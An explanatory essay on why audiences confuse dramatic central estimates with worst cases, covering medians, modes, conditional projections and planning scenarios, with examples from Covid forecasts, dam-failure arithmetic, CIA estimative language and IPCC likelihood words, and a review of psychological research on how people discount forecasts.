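# Why audiences take dramatic central estimates for alarmist worst cases

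## Medians, most likely paths and worst cases

A central estimate is a forecaster's figure for the median or most likely outcome. Most central estimates are unremarkable, because next year usually looks much like this one. In a few subjects the central estimate is itself drastic, such as when a new virus spreads through a population with no immunity or artificial intelligence improves very fast. Readers and officials often mistake such a figure for a worst case or an exaggeration. The reverse also happens when a government publishes a worst case so that hospitals and councils can prepare, and the public takes it for what the government expects.

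On 11 March 2020 Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, told reporters that without immunity, a vaccine or a therapy, experts expected 60 to 70% of the population to catch the new coronavirus, "so long as this remains the case", according to The Business Standard's *Two-thirds of Germans may get coronavirus*. The Week's *Up to 70 percent of Germans may get the coronavirus* gave the full range in its text, as the consensus among experts, but only the top of it in the headline. The headline of The Local's *Merkel warns Germany 'up to 70 percent of country could become infected'* (2020) also gave only the top figure. "Up to" makes the upper end of a narrow range sound like a ceiling, and "may" or "could" replaces "will". The editors had some excuse, since the German government had itself said "up to 70%" the day before, as the broadcaster DW noted. Later that day the Czech prime minister,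 Andrej Babiš, complained that "such statements rather cause panic" and said his country had taken strong measures to put "such worst-case scenarios" out of the question. He was treating the outcome experts thought most likely as the worst case.

### One forecast, several middles

Some of the confusion comes from the word "middle", which can refer to quite different numbers. Suppose an engineer has to estimate when an old dam will fail. Her uncertainty is lopsided because the dam cannot fail before today but might stand for decades. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, suits this kind of uncertainty. Under it, she thinks the dam is as likely to last half the median time or less as it is to last double or more. If the median is 5 years and sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.8, one standard deviation multiplies or divides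 the waiting time by about 2.2. She is then about two-thirds confident that the dam will fail between 2.2 and 11 years from now.

| Figure | Years until failure | Chance the dam has failed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.8 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.6 | 21% |
| Median | 5.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.9 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | 13.9 | 90% |

The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mode is the most likely value, at the peak of the curve. In a lognormal it equals the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), here 5 × 0.53. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In a lognormal it equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), here 5 × 1.38, and it is higher than the median because a small chance of a very long wait pulls the average up. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of outcomes should fall, so the median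 is the 50th percentile. The tails are the improbable outcomes at either end. For a dam, the long right tail is good news, and the frightening tail is the early one, below about 1.8 years.

Asked for one number, the engineer could honestly give 2.6 years (the mode), 5 years (the median) or 6.9 years (the mean), all from the same forecast. The phrase "most likely" also makes the mode sound more certain than it is. If the future is divided into single years, the dam is most likely to fail in the third, between two and three years from now, but the chance of that is only about 14%. The chance is 13% for the fourth year and 11% for the fifth. So even if she names the third year as the most likely, she thinks there is about a six in seven chance that the dam will fail in some other year.

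So a dam still standing after six years is weak evidence against her estimate. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff explains in *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that a single event can refute a probability only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%. Other probabilities have to be checked across many forecasts, by seeing whether they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If a well-calibrated engineer gave medians for a hundred dams, about fifty of the dams would outlast their medians.

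Official forecasters publish different kinds of central estimate. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent budget forecaster, uses a median. The OBR's *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts* explains that, all else equal, the outcome is equally likely to land above or below the forecast. The Bank of England's forecasts, at least up to 2024, were modes. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), a review for the Bank by the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, describes how the Bank's rate-setting committee first settled the most likely path for inflation, growth and unemployment and then drew a fan of shaded bands around it. The committee expected the outcome to fall in the narrow central band about 30% of the time and somewhere within the whole fan 90% of the time. If members thought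 inflation was more likely to overshoot than to undershoot, they added skew, which raised the mean above the published mode. The choice of statistic makes no difference when the fan is symmetrical, but it matters when the risks are lopsided, which is usually when people most want a forecast.

### Paths, projections and planning scenarios

Many forecasts are written as stories because a story is easier to follow than a curve. Forecasters usually write one by choosing the most likely next event at each point, which produces a modal path. Suppose an engineer describes a dam failure in ten steps (a wet autumn, a blocked spillway, an inspection that misses a crack, and so on) and gives each step an 80% chance, independent of the others. Although each step is likely, the probability of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

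Yet no other version is more likely. A story that departs from hers at one named step has a chance of under 3%. The other versions add up to the remaining 89% only because there are so many of them. Even if she judged every probability perfectly, a reader who checks her ten steps against events should expect about two to be wrong.

If 80% is the chance of each step considered on its own, the 11% figure assumes that the steps are independent. If one step going as expected makes the rest likelier, the whole story may be much more probable than 11%, though never more than 80%. If 80% is instead the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, the 11% holds without any assumption of independence. Choosing the likeliest next step each time also does not always produce the likeliest complete story. Suppose the first step goes one way with 60% probability and then splits into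 five equally likely branches, or goes the other way with 40% probability and does not branch again. Choosing step by step leads to a path with a 12% probability and misses the one with a 40% probability.

Something similar happens with medians. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, distinguishes the modal year and the median date from the date its computer model gives when every input is set to its median. The group warns that this last date can differ significantly from the median of the model's full set of simulations. Suppose, for example, that a second dam fails only when two valves have both failed, and that each valve's waiting time follows the table independently of the other's. Setting both valves to their medians gives an answer of five years. But the chance that both have failed within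 five years is only one in four, and the real median is 7.7 years.

A conditional projection is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held. Suppose the engineer calculated all her figures assuming that nobody repairs the dam, but there is a 30% chance that the owner will repair it next month, after which it would never fail. Her five-year median is still correct as a projection, but it is wrong as an unconditional forecast, because the chance of failure within five years is 35% and the overall median is about 7.9 years.

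Bernanke has good reason to call the distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts crucial. The Bank of England's central forecast was conditional on interest rates taken from the financial markets, tax and spending from the latest government announcements, energy prices from futures contracts, and an exchange rate set by a fixed rule. Committee members might believe none of these assumptions, so the figure that newspapers reported as the Bank's view of inflation was not necessarily the committee's best guess. Bernanke urged the Bank to give that forecast less prominence, publish alternative scenarios beside it and drop the fan charts. Those proposals were among the main themes in the reactions that Aikman and Barwell (2026) gathered from economists who follow the Bank closely.

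Climate science makes the same distinction in its vocabulary. In its *Glossary*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a possible future that, unlike a prediction, depends on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". It describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The *Glossary* also lists "business as usual", which meant a scenario with no new policies and development in line with recent trends. The phrase sounds like a forecast in ordinary English, and the IPCC notes that researchers now use it less often.

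Planning scenarios instead describe what an organisation should be ready for. The UK government calls its own reasonable worst-case scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says they are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen"; they describe the worst plausible form of a risk once officials have set aside the highly unlikely variations. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) repeats the warning almost word for word. For the dam, an emergency planner might take the 10th percentile, 1.8 years, and ask whether the town downstream could evacuate if the wall failed then.

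A worst case can still be fairly likely. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the planning scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has up to half the population falling ill, and officials put its likelihood at 5 to 25% over five years. The dam's most likely year, at 14%, falls within the same range. Someone who takes "worst case" to mean a one-in-a-thousand event would underestimate the likelihood of the pandemic scenario by a factor of at least fifty.

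### Four ways to mistake a figure

Audiences can mistake a central estimate for a worst case. The engineer gives five years as the median time until the dam fails, and the mayor hears "five years if we are very unlucky". He budgets for repairs in year five and thinks he has left a wide margin. He has accepted an even chance that the dam fails before then, and a one-in-ten chance that it fails in under two years. People misread Merkel's range in much the same way once it had become "up to 70 percent".

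Audiences can mistake a worst case for the central estimate. If the planner publishes the 1.8-year figure to plan the size of the evacuation, residents conclude that the experts expect a collapse in under two years. There is a 90% chance that the dam lasts longer than that, and if it does, the planner seems to have raised a false alarm, though she never made a forecast. People can make the same mistake with a planning figure such as the UK's 2020 Covid scenario. If the worst case is close to what scientists expect, they can also make the opposite mistake of taking a central estimate for a worst case.

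People sometimes mistake a mode for a median or a firm date. The engineer says that year three is the most likely year for the dam to fail, and a local paper reports that it will fail in year three, or that there is an even chance it will have failed by then. The chance of failure is 26% by the end of year three and reaches 50% at year five. A subtler form of this error occurs when people compare forecasts over time. If the engineer gives her mode one year and her median the next, she seems to have pushed the disaster back by more than two years, even though her beliefs have not changed. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made this mistake with its AI 2027 scenario by comparing an old modal year with new medians.

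Readers mistake a conditional projection for an unconditional forecast when they overlook its assumptions. Merkel's range of 60–70% applied to a population without immunity, vaccine or treatment. It matches the textbook arithmetic of herd immunity, in which an epidemic starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R of people are immune, where R is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. An R of 2.5 gives 60%, and 3.3 gives 70%. Measures that cut contact between people lower the number each case infects, so Babiš was partly right, since strong action could stop the figure from coming true. But he was wrong to call it a worst case, because it was closer to the expected result of doing little.

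A projection that assumes no change in policy may be the middle outcome under that assumption but a bad outcome among all the possibilities, because policy will probably change. Whether it is "central" or "worst case" depends on which possibilities the speaker has in mind, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about the label.

### Misreading and disbelief

In all four errors, the reader misreads what kind of figure he is looking at. A reader who disbelieves the estimate understands that the engineer means an even chance of failure within five years, but thinks she is wrong. A better label may correct a misreading, but it doesn't help a reader who has understood the label and rejects the estimate. It might even harden his disbelief by making plain how extreme the claim is.

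To tell them apart, one has to ask both what the reader thinks the forecaster believes and what the reader himself believes. If the mayor reports the engineer's view as "five years at the very worst", he has misread her. If he reports it correctly and adds that his own guess is twenty years, he disbelieves her, perhaps with good reason if the last three dams she warned about are still standing. A remark like the one Babiš made does not show which has happened, because "worst case" can be a sincere mistake about what Merkel meant or a polite way of rejecting her estimate.

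People sometimes overestimate how much danger experts see. In October 2005, with avian flu spreading, Fischhoff and three colleagues asked public health experts and technology experts for the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin spreading efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10%. The technology experts, whom Fischhoff describes as about the smartest lay audience imaginable, gave higher estimates. He thinks they probably saw how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability from it. The survey data can't confirm this, and he allows that they may instead have heard both camps of health experts and sided with the more anxious minority. But with an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, a 10% chance was ample reason for health experts to be alarmed, even if they thought a pandemic unlikely.

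Fischhoff's example also shows how a forecaster comes to be called alarmist. If officials had seemed to imply a 70% chance of a pandemic and none came, he writes, they might look alarmist in hindsight, even if they had meant 10% all along. Calling a forecaster alarmist is a claim about her motives as well as her estimate: that she wants to frighten people, or doesn't care whether she does. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012), writing about climate scientists, treat it as a word for a manner of speaking and contrast it with the restraint scientists expect of one another, which tends to make researchers cautious, dispassionate and understated. By that standard, a scientist can be called alarmist for announcing an accurate number with too much feeling or to the wrong audience. An accusation about motive is also harder to rebut than one about error, because data can support an estimate without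 showing why the forecaster gave it. The engineer's curve, for example, won't persuade the mayor that she has no interest in the repair contract.

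## Theories of why a dramatic estimate is discounted

The mayor who hears "five years" and takes it to mean "five years at the very worst" might be careless, or he might be drawing sensibly on what he knows about the people who usually send him such figures. Psychologists, linguists and economists have offered several explanations for reactions like his. Some explain why people misread an estimate, and others why they disbelieve it. Almost any of these explanations will fit a single dismissive remark after the event, so it is more useful to ask what evidence would count against each one.

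### Guessing what kind of figure it is

Suppose a mayor receives 100 reports, half giving medians and half giving worst cases, with no labels to distinguish them. Medians are seldom dramatic, so suppose a dramatic figure appears in 10% of the median reports and 60% of the worst-case reports. The mayor then sees 5 dramatic medians and 30 dramatic worst cases, so the chance that a dramatic figure is a worst case is 30 in 35, or 86%. He is right to read it as one, but he will therefore misread an engineer's honest but dramatic median without having made a mistake.

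A researcher can label her figure "central", but the label settles the matter only if nobody uses it for anything else. Suppose every report of a median carries the label, and so do 20% of worst-case reports, because a press officer was careless or the writer meant something looser by it. If dramatic worst cases outnumber dramatic medians six to one, there are six mislabelled worst cases for every five genuine medians, so a dramatic figure labelled "central" is a true central estimate only about 45% of the time.

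| Share of worst-case reports wrongly labelled "central" | Chance that a labelled dramatic figure is a true central estimate | Chance that a labelled ordinary figure is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 77% | 98% |
| 20% | 45% | 92% |
| 50% | 25% | 82% |

Careless labelling has little effect on how people read ordinary figures. Almost all the people it harms are honest forecasters whose central estimate happens to be extreme, and they can't fix the problem themselves because other people's labels caused it.

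If the mayor really reasons like this, his reading should depend on what he believes about his sources. If he believes that only one report in ten gives a worst case, the 86% drops to 40%. If he knows that a source publishes only medians, as the OBR does for its budget forecasts, he should accept even an alarming figure as a median. A reader who still took it for a worst case would not be reasoning this way.

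The weak point is the assumption that dramatic medians are rare. That may be true across all the reports the mayor receives, but in the first weeks of a new pandemic most honest medians are dramatic. If 60% of both median and worst-case reports are dramatic, the drama doesn't help him tell them apart, and the chance that he is reading a worst case goes back to 50%. A rule that works well in general can therefore mislead him about a new pandemic.

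The mayor may also disbelieve the estimate because it makes him trust the engineer less. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose the mayor is initially 80% sure that the engineer is reliable, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the dam will probably fail within five years. When she claims that it will, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises his belief in the claim to 50% and lowers his trust in her to 44%.

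Collins and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking 131 volunteers, most of them recruited through Lund University mailing lists, to rate the reliability of characters such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, before and after the character made a claim, for instance that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, unexpected claims lowered the speaker's rating by 1.1 points on average, and expected claims raised it by about half a point. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 online workers, expected claims again raised ratings by about half a point, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, with a margin of error that included zero. The loss of trust after unexpected claims, which is the part of the theory that matters most for dramatic forecasts, therefore didn't clearly replicate.

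Readers who reason this way may also often discount too much. In *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, Palonen (2016) points out that people usually know ordinary facts only through testimony too. When many reports of common events agree, that is evidence that the witnesses are reliable, which should make a report of something uncommon more believable. For example, a weather office that has been roughly right about drizzle for thirty years deserves some belief when it forecasts a catastrophic flood.

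### Splitting the difference

A simpler account is that people take a forecast as one opinion, compare it with their own, and settle somewhere in between:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. If the mayor's own guess is 20 years, the engineer's figure is 5 and w is 0.4, he ends up at 14. Psychologists measure w by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise. It is usually between 0.3 and 0.4, below the 0.5 that would suit two equally good, independent guesses. The mayor disbelieves the engineer's figure without misreading it, since he can repeat the figure and its meaning word for word.

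The formula treats good and bad news alike. A mayor who expected the dam to fail next spring would discount the engineer's estimate of five years in the same way, and would stay more frightened than the engineer. If people discounted alarming figures but fully accepted reassuring ones, prior belief could not be the explanation.

The weight w that people give an estimate may shrink as the gap between the estimate and their own view widens. Social judgment theory, which Sherif and Hovland set out in 1961, holds that a message changes attitudes most when it differs moderately from what the audience already thinks, and several persuasion experiments in the 1960s found that pattern. Ilan Yaniv later found, with numerical estimates, that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. But a falling weight alone doesn't justify toning down a dramatic figure. If the bolder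 of two figures is twice as far from the audience's view, it moves people less only if they give it less than half the weight.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments that varied the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice in fine steps, up to 150% of that estimate. People gave little weight to advice very close to their own view, mostly because they didn't bother to change their estimates. The weight peaked at a gap of about 64% and then fell slightly, though the decline was statistically significant in only three of the experiments. The distance people moved did not fall for far-off advice in any of them. On this evidence, an engineer who believes five years but says ten to sound reasonable will shift the mayor's estimate less than if she had said five.

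The participants, though, were estimating distances, calories and historical dates, and had no reason to resent the answer. A dramatic forecast may also differ from the reader's guess by a factor of ten or a hundred, and Schultze and colleagues allow that a decline might appear at larger gaps than they tested.

The same average weight on advice can result from quite different behaviour. A town where everyone moves 40% of the way towards the engineer's figure has the same average as one where 60% of people ignore her and 40% adopt her figure outright. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice studies and found that people often either keep their own number or adopt the adviser's. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people refused the advice more often than they compromised.

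The habit of picking one number can also lead people to the worst one. For *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in North Carolina and told them about two studies of the same environmental health risk. One group of 58 read that the first study found 110 cases of nerve disease per million people and the second found 240. When asked what precise risk they would regard as equivalent to this pair of results, the typical respondent said 180, close to the average of 175. But 13 of the 58 said 240, as if they had ignored the lower study. Of 29 people who read the results in the reverse order, one chose 240 and four chose 110. Someone who discounts a source so heavily that they ignore it and someone who fully accepts the most frightening figure may both be picking one number, but from different starting views.

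People may also give a lower estimate without doubting the experts. In the second experiment in Benjamin and Budescu's *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (2018), 937 people saw pairs of expert projections of sea-level rise at Californian ports, spanning 10 to 40 inches. Their own best estimates were two to four inches below the experts' average. Benjamin and Budescu suggest that participants may have clung to the status quo or suspected the gloomier expert of "alarmist" motives, or may reasonably have thought very high values less likely than low ones. The experiment asked for the most likely value, which would then be below the mean. In their first experiment, 130 students guessed 25.4 inches on average against an expert average of 25, so people don't always discount such figures.

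### Warnings that came to little

The mayor may also discount the estimate because of experience. Suppose he has watched three dams outlast the engineer's median failure dates, and that he initially thought two views of her equally likely. Either she is calibrated, and half of all dams fail by her median date, or she exaggerates, and only one in ten does. The chance of all three surviving is 12.5% if she is calibrated and 73% if she exaggerates. His confidence that she is calibrated should therefore fall from 50% to about 15%.

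Now suppose the three figures were worst cases, set at the 10th percentile, so that a calibrated engineer would expect nine dams in ten to outlast them. The chance that all three dams do so is 73% if the engineer is calibrated and 94% if she is an exaggerator whose worst cases come true one time in fifty. When all three survive, the mayor's confidence that she is calibrated should slip only to 44%. If he mistook the worst cases for forecasts, he will decide that she exaggerates, on evidence that should hardly have changed his mind. People who take a worst case for the expected outcome therefore make it harder for the next central estimate to be believed.

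On this explanation, a reader's first response is to disbelieve the forecaster, but he can also turn his experience into a translation rule ("when she says an even chance, she means one in ten") and so misread her. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister when Covid arrived, reasoned from earlier health scares in something like this way. A forecaster doesn't have to be wrong to lose credibility. Viscusi and colleagues warn that this will happen to an agency that announces one risk level and later has to revise it, even though the revision may only mean that better studies have come in.

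If audiences discount dramatic estimates because earlier predictions failed, people who never lived through those failures should be more willing to believe such estimates. A forecaster should also regain trust when a warning comes true, and a failed prediction should reduce trust only in the forecaster who made it. The last condition probably fails often. The mayor may distrust the engineer because other experts wrongly predicted disasters, even though an epidemiologist's record is almost no guide to an engineer's forecasts about dams.

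Audiences may also mistake successful or conditional warnings for false alarms. If a dam's owner reads a warning and repairs the dam, it stays standing and the warning looks wrong. A conditional projection can look wrong in the same way when its condition changes. Only experiments and field studies can settle how fast trust declines after real false alarms.

### Defending a comfortable picture

The explanations so far all describe readers trying to get the answer right, but others hold that a frightening forecast threatens something readers want to keep. Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire messages about global warming contradict a deep belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. People can resolve the contradiction by giving up the belief or by doubting the message, and doubting the message is easier.

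If this theory is right, the firmest believers in a just world should become the most sceptical after a dire message, and the effect should weaken if the same message ends with a workable remedy. Feinberg's evidence comes from two small experiments. In one, 97 undergraduates filled in a "just world scale", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. In the other, 45 people online unscrambled sentences about justice, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*.

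Belief in a just world may partly stand in for political conservatism, which is itself linked to doubts about climate change. The unscrambling task was meant to strengthen or weaken the belief temporarily, whatever people's politics, so it partly answers that objection if a few sentences about justice can really change such a deep conviction. The theory also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Global warming will hurt people who did nothing to cause it, so it seems unjust in a way that an earthquake or a failing dam may not.

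A related idea is that people assume life will go on as normal and fit each warning into that assumption. Researchers could distinguish this from belief in a just world by asking people about astonishing improvements as well as catastrophes. People who expect life to go on as normal should be equally slow to believe in either, whereas people defending a just world should resist only the catastrophes.

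The assumption of normality is usually correct, which is a problem for theories that call it a defence. For most purposes it is a good prior, meaning a good belief to start from before seeing specific evidence. It goes badly wrong with processes that compound. If 100 people have an infection today and the number doubles every three days, there will be about 100,000 cases in a month, yet almost nothing in the first week suggests growth on that scale.

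In *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman describes a reaction between defence and ambivalence, comparing the public to someone on a seesaw. People find it hard to keep in mind that a rare disaster is both terrible and unlikely, so they tend to focus on whichever the speaker neglects. When factory managers assured their neighbours that an accident was very improbable, the neighbours dwelt on how many people it could kill, but when managers kept talking about the possible deaths, someone soon asked whether an accident wasn't really unlikely. Sandman adds that people who are apathetic or in denial focus on the low probability without this prompting, because it gives them a reason to do nothing.

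Sandman draws on his consulting work, not on controlled trials, and he writes about real worst cases. A dramatic central estimate, by contrast, has no low probability to reassure the listener. If a forecaster stresses only how terrible the outcome would be, a listener looking for reassurance has to assume that the outcome is unlikely, and he then believes he has heard a worst case.

### Asking why she chose that number

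People don't always take numbers in conversation literally. A friend who says she waited a million years for a table means that she was annoyed. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) presents a model of how listeners work this out. The listener considers how likely each possible fact is, how the speaker would feel about it, and whether the speaker wants to convey the fact or the feeling. The listener then infers the combination that best explains the speaker's words.

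A simplified version shows why the listener's starting beliefs matter. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that a buyer really paid $1,000 for an electric kettle, in which case he would say so. You also think there is a 30% chance that he merely paid too much, and that one in ten such buyers would say "a thousand dollars" for effect. When he says it, exaggeration is three times as likely as the literal truth. For a laptop, the chance of a real $1,000 price might be 30%, and the same assumptions about exaggeration would make it only about 9% likely that he is exaggerating.

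Kao and colleagues measured people's beliefs about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops. Their model's interpretations correlated with those of human listeners at 0.97. The less probable a price seemed beforehand, the more often listeners took it as exaggeration. Listeners also interpreted round numbers more loosely than precise ones such as 1,001.

If people treat forecasts the same way, the mayor would misread "five years" as "I am very worried about this dam". The listener's suspicion depends on how likely he thinks it is that the speaker wants to express a feeling. That is quite likely when a friend complains about a kettle and ought to be unlikely in an engineering report. So the same figure should lose more of its literal meaning in a television interview than in a technical table. If it doesn't, the analogy with kettles is a poor one.

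Listeners also consider what a speaker left out. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) had people judge whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more or less than five inches. Two contestants, one rewarded if the judge decided on "more" and the other if the judge decided on "less", could each reveal a single stick. Of 723 participants, 67% expected a contestant to show her strongest evidence. When she revealed a stick only an inch to her side of the midpoint, these participants took it as the best she could do and leaned against her, to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others stayed at 50.

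A mayor who thinks the engineer is campaigning for repair money will assume that five years is the most alarming figure she could find, and so take it as her worst case, whatever she calls it. If he expected a campaigner to say two years, he may be calmer after hearing her estimate. He would take the same figure as a central estimate if it came from someone with no stake in the repairs.

The stick experiment tests the logic cleanly, but Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so the suspicious 67% may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their listeners also knew exactly what each contestant wanted and that she couldn't lie, whereas a newspaper reader knows less about an engineer's motives and honesty.

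Audiences can reasonably ask why a forecaster chose her words. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a study of Southeast Asian weather forecasters, found that the likelihoods they gave in warnings were related to how severe the weather would be. That would make sense if missing a deadly storm is worse for a forecaster than warning of one that never arrives. Preliminary evidence suggests the forecasters were unaware that they were doing this.

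### Politics and motive

North Carolina's sea-level assessment projected a rise of 39 inches by 2100, with a range from 15 to 55. Conservative groups campaigned against the projection because they worried about the economic damage it would do. Benjamin and Budescu recount that the state government then banned policies based on it. The 39 inches came from the middle of the range, and the campaigners could oppose it on economic grounds without mistaking it for a worst case.

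Suspicion of a speaker's motive usually leads people to discount an estimate by making them disbelieve it. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) catalogues the reasons people give for doubting claims on social media, including sensational wording and a claim's fit with the known agenda of whoever is making it. People should then be more likely to believe a claim that goes against the speaker's interest. Someone who distrusts Fox News, for example, may still accept its report that Joe Biden had won Arizona. By the same logic, the mayor should take the five-year estimate more seriously from the dam's owner, who will have to pay for the repairs, than from an engineer who might carry them out.

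Hearing a claim from an unreliable source can make people believe it less than they did before. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, belief in a claim fell after an unreliable speaker made it (a drug addict recommending Valium, for instance), by 0.7 points out of 10 in the first experiment and 1.7 in the replication. If each political camp treats the other's experts this way, every warning from one side will make the other less worried.

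In a model by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023), small biases can grow into large ideological differences in trust, even when everyone sees the same mixture of sources. People in the model judge a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning and experience. Someone whose reasoning leans slightly one way therefore judges like-minded sources to be right a little more often and trusts them a little more.

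Politics may not be a separate explanation. Two voters may discount by the same formula and draw inferences about sources in the same way, yet still disagree because they started from different beliefs and learned to trust different people. If political identity directly changed how people read a number, opposing partisans should read an anonymous forecast differently. Benjamin and Budescu labelled their experts only "A" and "B", and found no difference by political affiliation or by belief in climate change among their 937 participants, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents in roughly equal numbers. But they asked people to estimate from the projections in front of them, so a Republican and a Democrat could both answer "23 inches" and still disagree about whether the sea will rise at all.

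## Experiments on how people read likelihood words and ranges

Benjamin and Budescu's participants saw the experts' numbers. Most people come across a forecast in a sentence, with a word such as "likely", "possible" or "could". They have to work out how probable the forecaster thinks the outcome is, and whether the figure is her central estimate or an extreme.

Writers and readers can attach very different odds to the same likelihood phrase, as US intelligence analysts found in 1951. In March of that year the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which wrote forecasts for the US government, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the office's senior officers, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what the phrase meant.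 Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken them to be much lower. Kent then asked the analysts who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

The official had mistaken a forecast that war was more likely than not for a warning about a small chance of war. He can't have disbelieved the analysts, since he didn't yet know what they thought. Kent had given a 35% chance that no attack would come, and none did.

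Kent wanted fixed numerical ranges for a short list of words, and several organisations now have such lists. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares three of them, in which "likely" means 60 to 90% at NATO, 66 to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority and at least 66% at the IPCC. Teigen, a Norwegian psychologist who has studied these words since the 1980s, complains that people who draw up such lists rarely check whether readers understand the words as intended.

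In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how people read the IPCC's likelihood words. They had 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group of 65 had no guidance, while another group of 67 could click to see the IPCC's table of what the words mean.

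The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Only 3% of the unguided readers gave a range that lay wholly above 90%, while 32% gave one that lay wholly below it. The table helped a little, changing those shares to 6% and 27%. For "very unlikely", which means under 10%, about half the readers in both groups gave a range entirely above 10%. This is a strict test, since a reader who answers "85 to 100%" for "very likely" counts as only partly right. But readers' single best estimates also missed the IPCC's meanings, always by being too close to the middle of the scale.

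If readers generally take likelihood words to mean something closer to 50% than scientists intend, a drastic outcome described as "very likely" will sound less certain than it should, and a worst case described as "very unlikely" will sound more probable. The wording alone would then cause both of the main errors, even among readers who trust the source completely. Part of the shift may be noise, though. Nobody can answer above 100%, so a careless reader of "very likely" has more room to err downwards than upwards. Budescu and colleagues had also made some sentences harder to read by using negative terms, as in "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent.

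### Why "could reach" sounds like a maximum

The official lists are meant for events that either happen or don't, such as an invasion. Most dramatic forecasts are about an amount, such as the share of a population infected or the height of a flood, and a likelihood word in these forecasts also affects where people think the number falls.

In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a talk to decision researchers, Teigen (2025) describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked a class to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", and 80% wrote $1,000. He then asked what was "almost impossible" to win, and they wrote $1,000 again.

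People use "can happen" and similar phrases for the most extreme outcome in a range, a pattern called the extremity effect. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found it in five experiments that showed participants graphs and statements about future warming, sea-level rise and related matters. People attached "can" to the highest values, however improbable. The same thing happened in Norwegian and English, and with "could", "may" and "possible". "Will" tends to have the opposite effect. For example, people complete "the battery will last..." with the shortest time in the data.

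Suppose a hydrologist's median forecast is that a river will crest at 4 metres, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will pass 6. If she tells a reporter that the river "could reach 4 metres", her wording can lead readers to take the median for a maximum.

Her sentence is literally true of any height the river has some chance of reaching, so it doesn't tell the listener where 4 metres falls in her forecast. He has to work out why she picked that number. If she thought the river could reach 6 metres, saying so would have been just as true and more informative, because a river that reaches 6 metres has already passed 4. He concludes that she doesn't think 6 is a serious possibility, and hears "could reach 4" as "up to 4". He then has to guess what height she expects, which must be lower, perhaps 3 metres. She meant that the river had an even chance of rising above 4 metres, but he now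 thinks there is almost none.

His reasoning fits most speakers. Someone who had watched Teigen's class fill in those sentences would rightly expect the number after "possible" to be the highest value. The hydrologist is unusual in using "could" for her middle figure, and her sentence doesn't show this. Saying "will reach at least 4 metres" would have misled him in the other direction, by making 4 metres sound like a guaranteed minimum.

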